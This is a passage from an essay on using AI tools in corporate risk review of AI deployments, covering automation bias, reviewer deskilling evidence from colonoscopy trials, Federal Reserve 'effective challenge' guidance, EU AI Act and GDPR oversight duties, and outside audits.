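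Trials of any of these designs should run longer than a few weeks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Reviewers could similarly start out careful and become lax.

### Skill

Routine cases also teach reviewers what normal looks like. A junior who has read 100 files on meeting summarisers knows that these tools request calendar access, and notices when one requests payroll records. If a tool closes all such files, the junior never builds that knowledge and the senior expert slowly loses it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly argues that if AI handles the routine parts of examining blood smears, pathologists may lose the trained eye they need to recognise when the AI is wrong.

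The best-known data come from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use such a system for some of their patients. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

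The study was observational, without random assignment of patients or doctors, so a change in the kind of patient, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the decline could be slight or alarming.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

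| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Procedures without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later ones took place | While the doctors used AI on other patients | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% to 30.0% |

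Pedersen and colleagues suggest that alternating between procedures with and without AI may have made the Polish doctors less watchful whenever it was off. If so, the problem was more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and it might fade once the AI is gone for good. That would be reassuring for a company that switches its AI reviewer off for a month. It would be less reassuring for one that keeps the tool running and relies on the same experts to audit cases without it, because they would be alternating in the same way as the doctors.

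The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, not far from the Polish result. Three of the six got worse and three got better. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, but caution that doctors may improve anyway over so long a period.

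Risk review differs from colonoscopy in ways that make loss of skill more likely. The doctors still did many complete procedures themselves, with or without AI, but an expert in a company that automates its low-risk reviews may see no ordinary cases. In the 1,000-case example, high-risk cases are 5 per cent of submissions but 19 per cent of the cases the tool passes on. After a year of reviewing only those cases, an expert would base their idea of a typical deployment on ones the tool had flagged. A colonoscopist's detection rate also reveals a decline in skill within months, and few risk reviewers have a similar measure.

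The obvious remedy is rotation, in which each reviewer could spend one week in eight on a random selection of new cases from every tier, without the tool. The audits of closed cases can provide some of the same practice at no extra cost if the auditor reads the file afresh. With 100 such audits a year and five reviewers, each would see 20 ordinary files. Neither colonoscopy study tested how many unaided cases a person needs to stay in practice, so the number of cases suggested here is a guess that the company should check against reviewers' results on planted faults.

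New reviewers need more than that. They could work through old cases with known outcomes, assign each a tier with written reasons, and compare their answers with the original expert's. Old cases cost little to reuse and include rare disasters that a trainee might otherwise not see for years. But they go out of date, and trainees know their answers won't affect anything. Juniors should therefore also take real low-risk cases under supervision, even where the tool could close them faster. If a company cuts those hours as waste, it will have nobody to promote when its senior reviewers leave.

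### Where the freed hours go

The argument from expert attention holds only if the hours saved on reviewing meeting summarisers go to reviewing riskier deployments. An organisation could just as easily cut reviewers' paid hours or have them handle more requests.

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and it hasn't disclosed enough to show whether the remaining reviewers have more time for each hard case. The time that automation saves could instead go to covering more areas. The IAPP reports that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, expects the automated process to extend from privacy, safety and the other initial areas to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright. Wider coverage may well be a good use of the time, since someone then asks about copyright before a launch, but it doesn't give the riskiest products a longer review. The IAPP's report gives no figures on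 how reviewers' hours have shifted.

DataGrail's co-founder claims that AI lets staff do ten times the work, which is also a claim about volume. If each expert handles ten times as many cases, no case gets more attention than before.

A rise in requests can use up the time the tool saves, even if nobody intends it. In the 1,000-case example, the tool passes 235 cases to experts. If quick approvals encourage teams to submit more, and requests grow a little more than fourfold, experts will again face 1,000 cases and have no more time for each than they had before the tool. The tool's false clearances will also have grown from five to about 21. A fourfold increase is plausible given the growth in AI systems that BCG describes.

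More time per case may not help as much as advocates assume either. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people spent on their task and how accurate they were. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors, they found that slower people missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Experts reviewing complicated files probably gain more from extra time than online workers reading a table, but the company in the example needs them to gain a lot just to make up for what the tool misses.

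A company can measure all this, mostly with records it already has. It should record how many expert hours each high-risk case gets and how many planted faults the experts find, both before it introduces the tool and a year later. If the hours haven't risen, the company has gained speed or lower costs, which are legitimate aims, but it shouldn't justify the tool by saying that it frees experts to spend more time on high-risk cases. If the hours have risen but the experts find no more faults, the extra time would be better spent on something else, such as testing the systems directly instead of reading about them.

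### Effective challenge

An attentive and skilled reviewer still needs the power to stop a deployment. The guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026, included in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls this "effective challenge". It defines the term as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

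An AI reviewer could supply part of this. It may recall the rules better than a busy manager, and it has no financial stake in the launch. But it lacks the standing to refuse a product head who disagrees, as a senior risk officer can, and the product head can ask the tool's owner for a different threshold. The guidance also expects "individuals" to perform the challenge, so a bank could use the tool's findings in a challenge but would struggle to present them as the challenge itself.

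Human reviewers can also fail to meet the definition. A second-line analyst who confirms 15 first passes a day has the expertise and independence but does little critical analysis. If the analyst's manager also tracks how quickly files move, the analyst loses standing too. The Federal Reserve asks banks to watch for such conflicts of interest, including misaligned incentives between model developers and validators.

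Under the same guidance, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous and effective the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so a bank has some freedom in how it organises reviews. A well-tested tool that finds real faults might count for more than a separate department that finds none. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it neither authorises nor forbids an AI reviewer that runs on a language model. It is still useful for testing any arrangement, because a bank can ask what each human reviewer last changed.

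### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

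On a plain reading, these duties don't apply to an ordinary AI reviewer, because they cover high-risk systems and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include a company's internal review of its own AI. The list does include systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the duties might apply if a company also used its AI reviewer to score product managers on the honesty of their submissions.

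The duties do apply to many of the deployments under review. The CV tool, for example, needs human oversight whatever software the bank used to approve it. An AI reviewer can check that the file names an overseer and describes a stop button, but it can't tell from the file whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking. A bank that accepts the description as proof has examined neither the AI's review nor the human oversight.

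The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds a duty that already applies. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Using software to rank job applicants would ordinarily require one. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The law doesn't forbid drafting it with AI, and tools such as DataGrail's already do this, but the controller stays responsible for the result. If the AI reviewer wrongly decides that no assessment is needed, the company will be in breach even though no employee made the decision.

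In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and gives automation bias as one cause of review that isn't meaningful. The guidance concerns AI decisions that affect people's privacy, but a company could apply the same standard to people who review AI-drafted impact assessments, since they can hardly review an assessment if they lack the authority to reject it.

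### Does required oversight make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green objects to the many policies that let an agency use a controversial algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. He argues from research on automation bias that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, so the requirement protects nobody yet makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong. Another scholar, Madeleine Clare Elish, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision.

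Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

His argument is about governments, but it fits company risk review well. Meta says that experts "double-check" the AI's first pass, but without a figure for how many mistakes they catch, outsiders have no reason to be reassured. The same is true of a lawyer's signature on an automated assessment.

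One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. Experts doing their own work show less automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments, and both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses found that people with AI outperform people without it. This evidence weakens the first step of his argument but doesn't refute it, because people can do better with a good tool and still miss most of its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* illustrates this with a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

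Another reply is to accept that overseers are fallible and try to design oversight accordingly. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) borrows from the way democracies build distrust of officeholders into their institutions. In AI review, that could mean that a second person re-reviews some of the first person's cases, and that neither reports to the product team.

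A practical objection to dropping the requirement is that a company with a backlog might still use the tools, with no person involved. A named human also gives a rejected applicant or a worried employee somebody to appeal to, which has some value even if that person misses errors.

Green's central demand still holds despite these replies, and a company can meet it fairly easily. It can plant 50 faulty files and count how many its reviewers catch before it relies on human checking in a risk assessment. If they catch 45, the oversight deserves some credit, but if they catch only 15, the company should assess the tool as though nobody were checking it.

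### What an outside auditor adds

The company that runs such a test also has an interest in the result. Its internal auditors are separate from the product teams but work for the same board. The Federal Reserve's guidance expects internal auditors to judge whether model risk management is rigorous, generally without repeating the validation work. An outside auditor can go further and redo a sample of reviews.

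New York City already requires something like this for recruitment software. *BiasLab* summarises the city's Local Law 144 as barring employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the results are public. If the bank used its CV tool there, applicants could see how it treats men and women without relying on the bank's own review. An audit of the tool's scores would still miss what recruiters do with them, such as reading only the top 20 CVs.

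When an AI reviewer is audited, the auditor should choose the sample of cases, because the company would be tempted to offer its best files. Experts who haven't seen the original verdicts can then review those cases. The auditor can also read the logs of human decisions. An approval rate of 100 per cent or a median review time of 40 seconds would be better evidence of the quality of oversight than the written oversight policy.

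Outside audits also have weaknesses. The company usually pays the auditor, and the accusations against Delve, which it denies, show why it matters whether auditors test controls themselves. If the supplier updates the model every month, an annual audit of only the current version misses the other eleven. The auditor should therefore test whether the company's own procedure catches a bad update, for example by asking the company to run an old, faulty version of the tool through the usual checks and seeing whether anyone objects.
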